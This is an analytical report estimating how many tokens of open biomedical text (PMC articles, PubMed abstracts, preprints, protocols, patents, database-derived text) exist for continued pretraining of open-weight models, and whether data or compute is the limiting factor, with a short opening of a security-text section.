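# How much public biomedical and security text exists for continued pretraining, and whether data or compute is the limit

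## Continued pretraining and how its text is counted

Continued pretraining means training a finished language model further on new text, using the same method that produced it. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training runs text through the program and adjusts the weights slightly each time to give the actual next piece a higher probability. Developers first train on an enormous amount of general text, mostly web pages, to produce a base model. Several companies, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one of these open-weight models and continue training it on text they choose.

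People have used continued pretraining to adapt models to medicine, law, mathematics, programming and computer security. AI risk assessors focus particularly on biomedicine and security because expert knowledge in either field can help attackers as well as defenders. How capable a downloaded model can become in these fields depends partly on how much specialist text its new owner can find and how much computing they can pay for.

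### What the extra training changes

A base model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model, by continuing the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on security text, which did not change this behavior. When Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025) tested the model in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, they put five solved examples before every question so that it could infer the task and the form of the answer.

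The training objective explains why. For a text made of pieces x₁ to x_T, pretraining and continued pretraining both minimise

loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is a measure of how badly the model predicts each piece from what precedes it. Nobody has to label anything or write a model answer. Any prose will do, so the size of the available pile matters a good deal.

Instruction tuning comes after continued pretraining and uses example requests paired with good replies, from which the model learns to respond to a user. In *RedSage* (2026), Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues used both stages to train a security model of the same name, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base. The continued pretraining used mainly web text, 11.7 billion tokens of it (a token is roughly a word or part of one). The security conversations for instruction tuning came to about 353 million tokens, a thirtieth as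 much. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) similarly distinguishes continued pretraining on a domain, which uses large and relatively uncurated collections to shift a model's underlying representations, from general instruction tuning, which does not.

A third way to give a model specialist knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the weights unchanged. A search program finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, compares this to giving the model a tailored textbook. It is often the better choice for simple factual questions. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the methods using multiple-choice questions they wrote about 2024 events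 that could not have been in their models' training data. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The open model Mistral-7B scored 27.6% unmodified, 32.0% after continued pretraining on articles about the events, and 65.4% with retrieval. It scored 81.3% after supervised training on question-answer pairs, but another model had written those training questions from the same events, so part of the lead may come from familiarity with the format.

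The test that produced the 32.0% was weak, so the result is not enough to judge continued pretraining in general.

Yang and colleagues trained on a small body of text using LoRA, a technique that freezes the model's own weights and trains only a small add-on. Their result shows how little such light training achieves, but leaves open what training on billions of tokens would do. A trainer can also combine methods by continuing pretraining, tuning the result on instructions and then attaching a search tool, which needs the same specialist text to search.

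### Tokens, epochs and replay

Text for pretraining is counted in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and predicts. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of an English word per token, but this varies between tokenizers. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) reports 5.68 bytes of English Wikipedia per token with its own tokenizer and 4.51 with Qwen3.5's, so the same articles come to about 26% more tokens with the second. Two published corpus sizes that differ by a quarter may therefore describe the same amount of text. All five tokenizers in the comparison averaged fewer bytes per token on computer code than on English, so security text full of code yields more tokens per page than ordinary prose.

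Unique tokens are those left after duplicate and near-duplicate documents are removed. An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that total training tokens equal unique tokens times epochs, and that the compute a run needs grows with that total and with the size of the model. A run of three epochs over 4 billion unique tokens processes 12 billion tokens, so a report that gives only the 12 billion overstates the amount of unique text threefold.

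Researchers must choose what counts as a duplicate. Suryanto and colleagues looked for near-matches between whole documents, while Kassianik and colleagues removed repeated paragraphs. Neither method detects articles that report the same finding in different words.

Replay is general text that trainers mix into the specialist text, mainly to prevent forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as new training overwrites them. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 59.3% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 61.7% for the Llama model it came from. Replay can also improve performance in the specialist subject. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) gave models of 150 million parameters only 4 million tokens from a target domain. They found that mixing general text into the final stage had the same effect as having 1.09 times as many target-domain tokens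 for code, 1.49 times as many for mathematics and 1.87 times as many for instruction following.

Published totals of specialist text often include replayed general text, which makes the specialist portion harder to count. *DACP* (2025) describes a 50-billion-token set for continued pretraining, exactly half of which is general web text. RedSage's 11.7 billion tokens come from a mixture with a 30% replay ratio. If that share stayed the same through later processing, about 8 billion of the tokens were security text.

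### The basic estimate

Few repositories publish a token count, so most estimates come from a multiplication:

unique tokens ≈ documents × average tokens per document × share left after deduplication.

A hypothetical archive of 1 million articles, averaging 5,000 tokens each, holds 4 billion unique tokens if 80% of the text survives deduplication. The number of articles may be exact, since a catalogue can supply it, but the average length and the surviving share usually come from a sample or a guess. If the true average is between 4,000 and 6,000 tokens and the surviving share is between 60% and 90%, the total is between 2.4 and 5.4 billion unique tokens, and counting the articles more carefully would not narrow that range.

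RedSage shows how much the factors can vary in practice. It started from FineWeb, a cleaned web collection of about 15 trillion tokens, and used a trained classifier to select about 125 million security documents. These totaled 89.8 billion tokens, or about 720 per document. The 28,637 documents gathered by hand from known security sources averaged 5,231 tokens, seven times as many, but totaled only 150 million. RedSage then added replay text to the web selection and removed near-duplicates, which left 46.8 billion tokens. That is between 36% and 40% of the mixed text, depending on how one reads the 30% replay ratio, and about half the share assumed for the invented archive. An archive of edited journal articles should lose much less than a web crawl does, so the share that survives from one kind of source is a poor guide to another.

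### Four quantities that share one name

"How much text is there?" can mean four things, and the answers may differ by orders of magnitude.

Existing biomedical and security text includes hospital records, paywalled journals and incident reports that companies keep private. Trainers can obtain only part of it, depending on licences and technical access. Size on disk is a poor guide to how much text they can obtain. Cisco's crawler gathered over 4 TiB of raw material for Foundation-Sec-8B, but just under 25 GiB, about 0.6%, remained after text extraction and filtering for quality and relevance. The amount of unique text is smaller still, as the RedSage figures show.

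The text that the model has not yet learned matters most and is the hardest to measure. General pretraining corpora are now so large that they include much specialist writing. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, its 2025 model family. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports 32 trillion for the smaller of two open-weight models and 33 trillion for the larger, and says it prioritized scientific papers and technical reports when collecting long documents. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) lists 0.4 trillion tokens of financial, medical and legal text within a corpus of 19.7 trillion. That specialist text alone is 34 times the size of RedSage's web corpus. RedSage was trained on one token of new text for about every 3,100 used to pretrain its base model.

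A trainer who adds a million open-access papers to such a model's training data is thus partly repeating papers it has already seen. But seeing a text does not mean the model has learned it. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models from scratch and found that a token in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one, so a second reading still gave most of the benefit of new text. Conversely, a paper the model never saw may add little to what it has learned from reviews and textbooks. Whether the model has learned a text is therefore a matter of degree. One practical approach, used by Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Replay on Demand*, is to pick new training samples by how much the model can still learn from them and replay samples by what it has begun to forget.

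### Whether more text or more computing would help

For a given model, let L(U, C) be the loss on held-out specialist text after the best possible training run with U unique tokens of specialist text and an amount C of compute. A well-funded trainer is data-limited if ten times the text would lower the loss more than ten times the compute would, so that L(10U, C) < L(U, 10C), and compute-limited if L(10U, C) > L(U, 10C).

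Whether data or compute is the limit depends on how much of each the trainer has. A trainer with 4 billion unique tokens and enough compute to process them once is limited by compute. Ten times the text would help only by letting the trainer choose better text, since the compute would still cover only 4 billion tokens. Ten times the compute would allow up to ten epochs. RedSage was in a roughly similar position. It divided its 46.8 billion tokens into 20 parts and stopped training after five to control the cost.

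A second trainer has a budget that already covers ten epochs. Ten times as much text would let it replace nine repeats with new material, while ten times as much compute would let it make a hundred passes over the same 4 billion tokens. Chai and Xiong found in their experiments that repeated tokens were, on average, half as valuable as new ones after roughly four to ten epochs, depending on the training budget per parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that a model with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, eventually got worse with further repetition. The second trainer is limited by data if large models behave the same way when they resume training, but experiments on small models trained from scratch cannot establish that they do.

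A well-funded trainer is nearer to the second case, but how near depends on the size of the specialist corpus. A large training budget would soon exhaust a corpus of 5 billion tokens, but a single pass through 500 billion tokens could use all of it. Trainers can also use compute to produce more text, by having a model rewrite documents or generate new ones. Solar Open's developers produced 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens this way. The answer therefore also depends on whether synthetic text can replace new specialist writing.

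Whether data or compute is the limit matters most for models whose weights are public. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards later. Once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies, and tests done before the release cover only the original version. Kassianik and colleagues assert, without citing evidence, that serious threat actors already have the compute and data to train their own models. If compute is the limit, the capability such actors can add to a released model will rise as hardware gets cheaper, even if nothing new is published. If text is the limit, cheaper hardware adds little, and an assessor can estimate how much the model could still improve from the amount of text it has yet to learn.

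## Biomedical papers, preprints and protocols, counted by repository

Most public biomedical text comes from two databases of the US National Library of Medicine. PubMed is an index with a short record for each paper, usually including the abstract but not the full text. PubMed Central (PMC) is an archive of complete articles. A training set called "PubMed" may contain abstracts or full articles, and an article is about thirty times as long as its abstract. Smaller amounts of text come from bioRxiv and medRxiv, two servers for preprints (manuscripts posted before peer review), and from collections of protocols, which are step-by-step laboratory procedures.

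Together these sources hold roughly 50 to 95 billion unique tokens of open text, most of it PMC articles. The range is wide because average article length, the size of the reusable part of PMC and the amount of duplication are uncertain.

### The length of an article

Few people have measured how many tokens a biomedical article contains. *Teaching LLMs How to Learn with Contextual Fine-Tuning* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2025) lists token counts by journal for OpenMedText, a training set of 121,489 articles from the open-access publisher MDPI and 29 open textbooks. The counts use the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The articles total 901 million tokens, or about 7,400 each. The 16,218 articles from *Cancers* contain 144.4 million tokens, about 8,900 each, while the average is 9,200 in *Biomolecules* and only 2,800 in *Clinics and Practice*. The textbooks add only 7.7 million tokens.

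The average of 7,400 tokens covers only the abstract, introduction, methods, results and discussion of each article. Choi and colleagues dropped references, tables, figures, captions and supplementary material. All the articles come from a single publisher, and 36% come from one journal of environmental research and public health. That journal's articles average 7,000 tokens, so a set with more molecular biology would probably have a higher average.

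*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. After filtering, its PMC portion has 3.83 million articles in 147.1 gigabytes, a reported 36.8 billion tokens. That averages 9,600 tokens per article, 30% more than in OpenMedText, a much smaller collection.

The 36.8 billion figure looks like a conversion from file size. Apart from rounding, each token count in the training mixture table, in billions, equals the file size in gigabytes divided by four. Four bytes per token is a reasonable guess for English, but the same articles would hold 32.7 billion tokens at 4.5 bytes per token and 42.0 billion at 3.5. Tokenizers tend to split gene names, drug names and strings of numbers into many pieces, so biomedical writing may well need more tokens than ordinary prose of the same length.

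The average also depends on which parts of each article the compilers kept. Kandpal and colleagues converted the whole XML file of each PMC article to text, with no special rule for removing particular parts. Captions alone can add many tokens. *Beyond Captions* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.65 billion tokens in BIOMEDICA, an archive of more than 24 million figures with their captions from PMC articles, and 19.89 billion with the paragraphs that discuss each figure.

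The 13.65 billion tokens average about 2,300 for each of BIOMEDICA's 6 million articles. Adding that to OpenMedText's 7,400 gives 9,700, very close to the Common Pile's average of 9,600. Some of this agreement is luck. The 13.65 billion tokens also average about 570 per figure, which is long for a caption, so they may include tokens that represent the images. Still, the difference between 7,400 and 9,600 is about what one would expect from keeping or dropping captions, tables and references. The estimates below use 7,400 tokens per article as the low value and 9,600 as the high one.

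### The PMC Open Access Subset

PubMed Central (PMC) reported that it held 11.8 million articles in mid-2026. Many are free to read but not to reuse. This estimate counts only the PMC articles and preprints under Creative Commons or similar licences, which PubMed Central describes in *PMC Open Access Subset*.

The description doesn't give the number of articles in the subset, and people who have used the subset report different figures. *A Large-Scale Vision-Language Dataset Derived from Open Scientific Literature* (2025) gives 6 million articles for BIOMEDICA, which its developers built from the subset (*BIOMEDICA*, 2025). Touchent, Godey and de la Clergerie (2025) give approximately 4.5 million in *Biomed-Enriched*. Kandpal and colleagues started from 4.07 million.

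The lowest figure is low because Kandpal and colleagues included only articles licensed under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, which allow anyone to reuse and adapt a work for any purpose. If the full subset had 6 million articles when they collected their data in late 2024, about two thirds of them had one of these licences.

The 4.5 million figure probably comes from an older copy of the subset. According to infoDOCKET's *Now Home to More than 5 Million Articles* (2018), the subset passed 2 million articles in May 2018. If it then grew steadily to 6 million at the start of 2025, it would have added about 600,000 articles a year and reached 4.5 million in mid-2022.

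The same line reaches 6.9 million in mid-2026. The subset's share of the whole archive gives a rough check. PMC had 5 million articles in July 2018 and has since added about 860,000 a year, so it probably had about 10.6 million at the start of 2025. The subset was then about 57% of PMC, and the same share of PMC's current 11.8 million articles is 6.7 million. A range of 6.0 to 7.5 million allows for BIOMEDICA's count being slightly too high for its date, or for faster growth since.

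The last factor is the share that survives cleaning. Kandpal and colleagues kept 94% of their PMC articles after removing non-English documents, very short ones and near-duplicates. Measured in bytes they kept 93%, compared with 22% of their openly licensed web pages and 36% of a library of scanned natural-history books. The estimate is then:

low: 6.0 million articles × 7,400 tokens × 0.94 = 42 billion tokens

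high: 7.5 million articles × 9,600 tokens × 0.94 = 68 billion tokens

An exact count from the operator would remove somewhat less than half of this uncertainty. The rest is uncertainty about article length, and much of that depends on which parts of an article are kept.

### Checking the estimate against other corpora

Touchent and colleagues split their 4.5 million articles into 133 million paragraphs, about 30 per article, and discarded any shorter than 64 tokens. The corpus therefore holds at least 8.5 billion tokens. If its articles have the average lengths used above, its paragraphs average 250 to 325 tokens, or roughly 190 to 240 words. That is normal for a scientific paper, so the figures are at least consistent. Each training run on the corpus processed 33.6 billion tokens, or about 7,500 per article if the run was a single pass.

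Touchent and colleagues also list three earlier medical models, whose training sets suggest very different sizes for PMC. BioMistral used 3 billion tokens from the Open Access Subset. Meditron used 46 billion from full papers, PubMed abstracts, clinical guidelines and general replay text. PMC-LLaMA used 75 billion from the subset and medical textbooks.

BioMistral's 3 billion tokens can only be a small part of the subset, and Meditron's 46 billion fits the estimate well enough. PMC-LLaMA's 75 billion is harder to reconcile with it. The subset was smaller when its developers collected their text, and even 5 million articles would have to average 15,000 tokens to reach 75 billion. The textbooks, repeated passes over the same articles, or a tokenizer that cuts scientific words into smaller pieces may account for some of the difference.

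### Abstracts

PubMed covers far more papers than PMC but has much less text on each. NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed Milestone* (2022) reported the 35 millionth citation in December 2022. NLM releases the full index every year, and NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed 2026 Baseline Released* (2026) lists 1,334 files in the latest release. Each file usually holds up to 30,000 records, which would make about 40 million records and imply growth of about 1.6 million a year since the milestone.

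Many records have no abstract, especially those for older papers, letters and editorials. If 60% to 75% have one, there are 24 to 30 million abstracts. The nearest measurement of abstract length is from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The 2.5 million arXiv abstracts in the Common Pile average about 240 tokens, at four bytes per token. Medical abstracts often have headed sections for methods, results and conclusions and tend to be longer, so 350 tokens is a sensible high estimate.

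low: 24 million abstracts × 240 tokens = 5.8 billion tokens

high: 30 million abstracts × 350 tokens = 10.5 billion tokens

Each article in the Open Access Subset normally includes its abstract. Removing those 6.0 to 7.5 million abstracts from the PubMed set leaves 4.0 to 8.4 billion tokens that the full texts do not already contain. For most papers in PubMed, only the abstract is openly available.

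### peS2o and the problem of the same paper twice

The largest scientific source in the Common Pile is peS2o, a collection of papers that the Allen Institute for AI extracted mostly from PDF files. Kandpal and colleagues kept the 6.12 million papers that had open licences and remained after cleaning. These take up 182.6 gigabytes, or 45.6 billion tokens by the same conversion, an average of about 7,500 tokens per paper. The training mixture table shows 273.9 billion tokens because the trillion-token run went through peS2o six times.

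The scientific part of the Common Pile, which includes peS2o, PMC, arXiv papers and arXiv abstracts, comes to 88 billion tokens. PeS2o makes up 52% of it and PMC 42%. The total counts some text more than once, so the amount of distinct scientific writing is smaller, probably by a lot.

The papers in peS2o are largely biomedical. The label "medicine" applies to 2.44 million of them and "biology" to 1.52 million, and a paper can carry both. The biomedical part is therefore between 2.4 and 4.0 million papers, or 18 to 30 billion tokens. Kandpal and colleagues selected these papers by nearly the same licences as their PMC articles and at about the same date, so many of them are probably in PMC too.

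Yet their deduplication removed very little. They compared documents across all sources and treated two as duplicates if more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words) matched. PeS2o lost only 2.8% of its papers between the raw and final versions. Deduplication presumably accounts for this loss, since the other step listed for peS2o masks personal information and should remove no documents.

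It is possible that peS2o and PMC hardly overlap. It is much more likely that the test misses most of the overlap, because a 20-gram is very easy to break. A single changed word in the middle of a text spoils all 20 of the runs that contain it. If a fraction p of the words differ at random between two copies of a paper, the share of runs that still match is

(1 − p)²⁰,

which falls below 90% once p exceeds 0.53%, or about one word in 190. The PMC copy comes from a publisher's XML file and the peS2o copy from software that reads PDFs. Citation markers, hyphens at line ends, symbols and page headers can easily differ more often than that. In practice the differences come in clusters, which spoil fewer runs than scattered ones do, so the true threshold is somewhat more forgiving. But a paper with 50 citations in 6,000 words could fail on the citation markers alone.

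Assuming that between half and nine tenths of peS2o's biomedical papers are also in PMC, peS2o adds 2 to 15 billion tokens of biomedical text beyond what is in PMC. Measuring the overlap would require matching papers by their identifiers rather than their text, which is not difficult when both collections keep the identifiers.

PMC's low weight in Kandpal and colleagues' training mix is not much evidence against using it for biomedicine. They used peS2o six times in their main training run but PMC only once, and left PMC out of the final stage, which they reserved for high-quality sources. They based the weights partly on how well small models trained on each source did in tests of general knowledge and common sense, and a source that helps little with such tests may still be very good for biomedicine.

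### Preprints

Preprint servers also contribute duplicates, since many preprints later become journal articles. Authors usually revise the manuscript before publication, and by the arithmetic above, even light editing can cause deduplication to miss the match. PMC's Open Access Subset also includes some preprints, so the same study can appear three times in a carelessly assembled corpus.

For the size of bioRxiv and medRxiv, suppose that they hold 300,000 to 500,000 manuscripts between them. This is a working assumption and not an operator's count. If preprints are about as long as articles, the arithmetic is:

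low: 300,000 manuscripts × 7,400 tokens = 2.2 billion tokens

high: 500,000 manuscripts × 9,600 tokens = 4.8 billion tokens

If half of the preprints also appear as open articles, 1.1 to 2.4 billion tokens remain after removing the duplicates. Even if that share is wrong by a factor of two, the total changes little because PMC is so much larger. Preprints matter more for their timing than their volume, since they can describe a finding months before it appears in a journal.

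### Protocols and methods sections

Protocol collections are smaller still. Well-known ones include protocols.io, a website where researchers post their procedures, and the journals Bio-protocol and STAR Protocols. Operators' counts would make for a better estimate, but a generous upper bound is enough to show the scale. Suppose that all such collections together hold between 20,000 and 100,000 open protocols, with an average length between 2,000 tokens and that of a full article:

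low: 20,000 protocols × 2,000 tokens = 0.04 billion tokens

high: 100,000 protocols × 7,400 tokens = 0.74 billion tokens

Even the high value is less than 2% of the low estimate for PMC. Articles in protocol journals may already be in PMC, which would make the addition smaller.

Most open writing about laboratory methods is in ordinary papers. The amount is unclear because Biomed-Enriched, which labels every paragraph by type, puts methods, results and discussion into a single class called "study". If methods sections make up between a tenth and a quarter of the average article, the Open Access Subset contains 4 to 17 billion tokens of them, at least five times the upper bound for protocol collections. However, methods sections are not equivalent to protocols, because they often summarize a technique for readers who already know it and may refer to an earlier paper for the details.

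The labels in Biomed-Enriched show that descriptions of individual patients' cases are scarce. Touchent and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct label 400,000 paragraphs, then trained a much smaller model on the results to label the rest. The smaller model identified about 2 million paragraphs that describe an individual patient's case, 1.5% of the corpus. At 250 to 325 tokens each, they total about 0.5 to 0.65 billion tokens. Hospitals cannot publish their records, so published case reports are one of the few open sources of such descriptions. A trainer who wants one specific kind of biomedical writing may run out of it long before using all of PMC.

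### Yearly growth

At 600,000 new articles a year, the Open Access Subset gains 4.4 to 5.8 billion tokens. If all the roughly 860,000 articles PMC adds each year had open licences, the gain would be at most 8.3 billion. New PubMed abstracts add less than 0.6 billion tokens a year, and some of them belong to the same articles.

The stock of open biomedical text thus grows by roughly a tenth each year, which is fast for a literature that is centuries old. Kandpal and colleagues found that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later. By the straight-line estimate used above, so did about half of the Open Access Subset at the start of 2025. Waiting for new articles does not help model trainers much, though, because a year's worth holds only about half as many tokens as RedSage's 11.7-billion-token web corpus.

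### The total

Without overlaps, the values total 49 to 94 billion tokens. Both ends are unlikely, since reaching either would require every uncertain factor to be off in the same direction. Even 94 billion tokens is about 0.26% of Qwen3's pretraining corpus, small enough that a recent base model could already have been trained on most of it.

| Source | Documents | Tokens (billions) | Tokens without overlaps (billions) | Confidence |
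|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC Open Access Subset | 6.0–7.5 million | 42–68 | 42–68 | Moderate: current size extrapolated, article length measured on smaller sets |
| PubMed abstracts | 24–30 million | 5.8–10.5 | 4.0–8.4 | Moderate to low: share of records with abstracts assumed, length borrowed from arXiv |
| Biomedical papers in peS2o | 2.4–4.0 million | 18–30 | 2–15 | Moderate for the size, low for the overlap with PMC |
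| bioRxiv and medRxiv | 0.3–0.5 million | 2.2–4.8 | 1.1–2.4 | Low: number of manuscripts and overlap assumed |
| Protocol collections | 20,000–100,000 | 0.04–0.74 | 0.04–0.74 | Low for the figure, high that it is a small part of the whole |
| All sources | – | – | 49–94 | Moderate for the order of magnitude |

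## Patents and biological databases turned into text

Patents and biological databases are further sources of biomedical text. The cleaned Common Pile has nearly twice as much patent text as scientific writing, but most patents have nothing to do with biology. Databases of molecules, proteins and genes can yield tens of billions of tokens once a program has written their records out as sentences. The amount depends heavily on how the programmer chooses to write those sentences.

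### Patents in the Common Pile

The cleaned Common Pile contains 17.03 million US patents and published patent applications in 661 gigabytes of text. Kandpal and colleagues' training table implies 165 billion tokens, but that is again the file size divided by four bytes per token. The same files would hold 147 billion tokens at 4.5 bytes per token and 189 billion at 3.5.

The true figure may well be towards the upper end, because patents are full of measurements, part numbers and chemical names, which tokenizers cut into small pieces. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about two trillion tokens of open text, contains about 23 billion tokens from 14 billion words of financial documents. That is about 1.6 tokens per word, compared with the usual 1.3, though some of the difference is probably because the documents are in several languages.

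Cleaning kept 84% of the patent documents but only 66% of the text. Kandpal and colleagues removed almost nothing from within patents, so the loss must come from dropping whole documents. The dropped documents averaged 105 kilobytes, 2.7 times as long as those kept. One filter, meant to remove bad scans, discards documents whose words are too rare in ordinary English. It may also discard patents with long genetic sequences or chemical tables, which would mean biology lost a disproportionate share of its text. Deduplication could also explain why the dropped documents were longer. When two filings differ only in a page of legal claims, that page is a smaller part of a long document, so long pairs are more likely to count as duplicates.

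### The life-science share

Patent offices label each application with codes from the Cooperative Patent Classification, a shared scheme of technical subjects, and the US office publishes these codes in bulk. Anyone could use them to count life-science patents exactly, but would first have to decide which codes qualify. The choice isn't obvious, since the main heading for medicines also covers toothpaste and cosmetics.

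In place of such a count, suppose that 5% to 10% of US patent documents deal with biotechnology, medicines or biochemistry. The average document in the cleaned set has about 9,700 tokens. Life-science patents often run longer, so the high estimate allows them half as much again:

low: 17.0 million documents × 5% × 9,700 tokens = 8 billion tokens

high: 17.0 million documents × 10% × 14,600 tokens = 25 billion tokens

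As a rough check, a US government list of cancer-related patents and applications from 1976 to 2016 has 269,353 documents, equal to 1.3% of the 20.3 million patent documents in the Common Pile before cleaning. Cancer is only one area of medicine and the list stops in 2016, so 5% seems a reasonable low estimate for all the life sciences. Including medical devices might double the number of documents, but much of their text is about mechanical engineering.

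### Why a patent token is worth less

Many patents repeat each other. The US patent office publishes most applications, then publishes any patent it grants, usually with nearly the same long description. Applicants can also file follow-up applications that reuse the description word for word and change only the claims. A group of filings that cover the same invention or closely related ones is called a patent family.

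Deduplication can easily miss these copies because published applications number their paragraphs and granted patents do not. If the numbers stay in the text and come every 100 words, each one changes about 20 of every 100 runs of 20 words, so only about 80% of the runs match. That is below the 90% that Kandpal and colleagues required, so both copies are kept. If between a third and a half of the life-science text repeats another filing in the same family, 4 to 17 billion unique tokens remain. Adding them to the papers, preprints and protocols gives a total of 53 to 111 billion.

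Patents also contain boilerplate, such as standard passages on how to interpret terms and on why the examples do not limit the invention. Kandpal and colleagues stripped repetitive passages from several other sources but not from patents. USPTO's *Patent Grant Full Text*, the official file of every US patent since 1976, also leaves out the drawings, although the descriptions constantly refer to numbered parts of figures.

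Patent claims are also hard to learn from because they often cover more than the inventors tested. They define what competitors may not make or sell, so lawyers draft them as broadly as the patent office will allow. A claim might cover every protein at least 80% identical to the one the inventors tested, and forty diseases when they studied one. A model cannot learn from the claim which of these combinations anyone has tried.

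To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. Companies patent some work that they never publish elsewhere, so patents contain information that journals lack.

### Why Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter

Kandpal and colleagues included only a quarter of the patent text, about 41 billion tokens, in the training data for their one-trillion-token model. They set this weight by judgement, guided by the same kind of small-model tests as for PMC. They single out patents for unusual wording, terminology and repetition when explaining why the sources need different weights.

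One of their side experiments suggests that they could have used far more patent text. Patents supplied 233.5 billion tokens in the first stage, which was two thirds of that stage and about 1.4 passes over all the patent text. The second stage used the standard mixture, and the third used better sources with no patents. Patents made up about 24% of the whole run, compared with 4% in the main one. The model averaged 53.5 on general tests, against 53.8 for a run with the same settings that used the standard mixture throughout.

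So a large amount of patent text did little harm when better text followed it. As with PMC, the low weight is weak evidence about what patents would add to a biomedical model, since the medical questions in MMLU were only a small part of the tests.

### From a database record to a sentence

Biological databases contain much less prose than patents. A typical entry is a row of values, such as a molecule's structure, a protein's name, a temperature and a measurement. *TheBioCollection* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) converted public databases of molecules, proteins, genetic sequences and cells into a corpus of 52.6 billion tokens, and training on it improved a model's scores on corresponding biological tests.

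They first wrote each row as a description that makes sense by itself. One example, from a record of how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, names both, gives the acidity and temperature of the experiment, and reports a measured constant of 2 nanomolar. It also calls the binding strong, for readers who may not know what that number implies. Molecules appear in SMILES, a notation that writes a chemical structure as a line of letters and symbols, and special tags separate these strings from the surrounding prose.

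Seo and colleagues then ran standard scientific software on the records and added the results to the descriptions. Their example is a molecule with nine non-hydrogen atoms. Its SMILES string is 16 characters long, and the finished description has about 310 words and numbers. The description gives the molecule's weight, counts its rings in several ways and lists the neighbours of individual atoms. Seventeen of the values are zero, including the numbers of charged atoms and amide bonds. For proteins, the software adds features of the folded shape, and for DNA, simple statistics such as the proportion of the letters G and C.

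Other records combine several databases. Seo and colleagues used networks of known biological relations to decide which entries belong together, then filled in the details from the original sources. A record about one protein can include its function, the molecules that bind to it and the changes in gene activity those molecules cause in a given type of cell.

Part of the corpus is questions and answers, some from existing public sets and others that Seo and colleagues generated from the databases. One kind of question gives the model a stretch of DNA containing a single feature and asks for the feature's position, so that a program can check the answer. The team made 12 million records about protein binding alone, before removing those that were too long. About 30% of all the question-and-answer records include worked examples.

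The 52.6 billion tokens exclude 54.0 billion tokens of scientific papers that Seo and colleagues used in the same training. These papers provide a check on the estimates for PubMed Central and the preprint servers. The 6.43 million documents labelled PubMed total 48.8 billion tokens. They average 7,600 tokens each, which is the length of a full article rather than an abstract. Both the number of documents and the number of tokens fall within the ranges estimated for PubMed Central's Open Access Subset. The 0.58 million bioRxiv and medRxiv documents total 5.2 billion tokens, and both figures are slightly above the high values assumed for preprints.

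### Why the count cannot be added to a count of prose

The database text contains 52.6 billion tokens and the papers contain 54.0 billion, but adding the two counts would be a mistake.

Much of the database text comes from templates. After enough examples, a model can predict each fixed word of a template with a probability p close to 1, so the word's contribution to the training loss, −log p, is close to zero. The model learns almost nothing more from these words, but each one still takes as much computing as any other token.

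The computed properties raise a subtler problem. If X is a molecule's structure and f(X) is everything the software calculates from it, then

H(X, f(X)) = H(X),

where H is entropy, the average amount of information in a record. The calculated values add no information because anyone with the structure and the software can reproduce them. They may still help a language model, which cannot run the software while it reads. A worked solution helps a student in much the same way, even when it follows entirely from the question. But a longer description doesn't mean that more is known about the molecule.

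Genetic sequences can inflate a token count even faster. A human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. At three letters per token, that is about 1 billion tokens, the same number as in 140,000 journal articles. A second person's genome would add another billion, although only about one letter in a thousand would differ from the first.

The builder's choices can change the total by a factor of 100. The following table shows this for a hypothetical database of 20 million molecules, with rough guesses for the length of each version:

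| What the builder writes for each molecule | Tokens per molecule | Total tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES string only | 12 | 0.24 |
| Name, formula and SMILES string | 60 | 1.2 |
| Full description with computed properties | 700 | 14 |
| Full description and two questions with answers | 1,500 | 30 |

Worked examples have a similar effect. If 30% of the questions come with three examples, each as long as the question and its answer, the question-and-answer text becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 times as long.

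Deduplication removes only some of the repetition. Seo and colleagues gave each record a key, such as a molecule's standard identifier or a hash (a short code computed from the text), and dropped any record whose key had already appeared. But the same measurement can still appear in a molecule's description, in a linked record about a protein and in the answer to a question.

The number of tokens of structured biological data is therefore partly a design choice, as it is for text that a model has rewritten. A trainer could get ten times as many tokens from the same databases by writing longer descriptions and more questions. That should not count as ten times the text when judging whether training is data-limited, because only new measurements can add to what the databases contain. A better measure would be the number of distinct records, or the size of the corpus after compression, which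 shrinks repeated templates to almost nothing.

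## Security databases, write-ups and malware reports, counted by source

Public writing on computer security is spread over vulnerability databases, exploit archives, reference catalogues, company websites and news sites. Most of these are small, and none is equivalent to PubMed Central. Together they hold roughly 0.3 to 2.3 billion unique tokens. The low estimate for biomedical papers is about 20 times the high end of that range.

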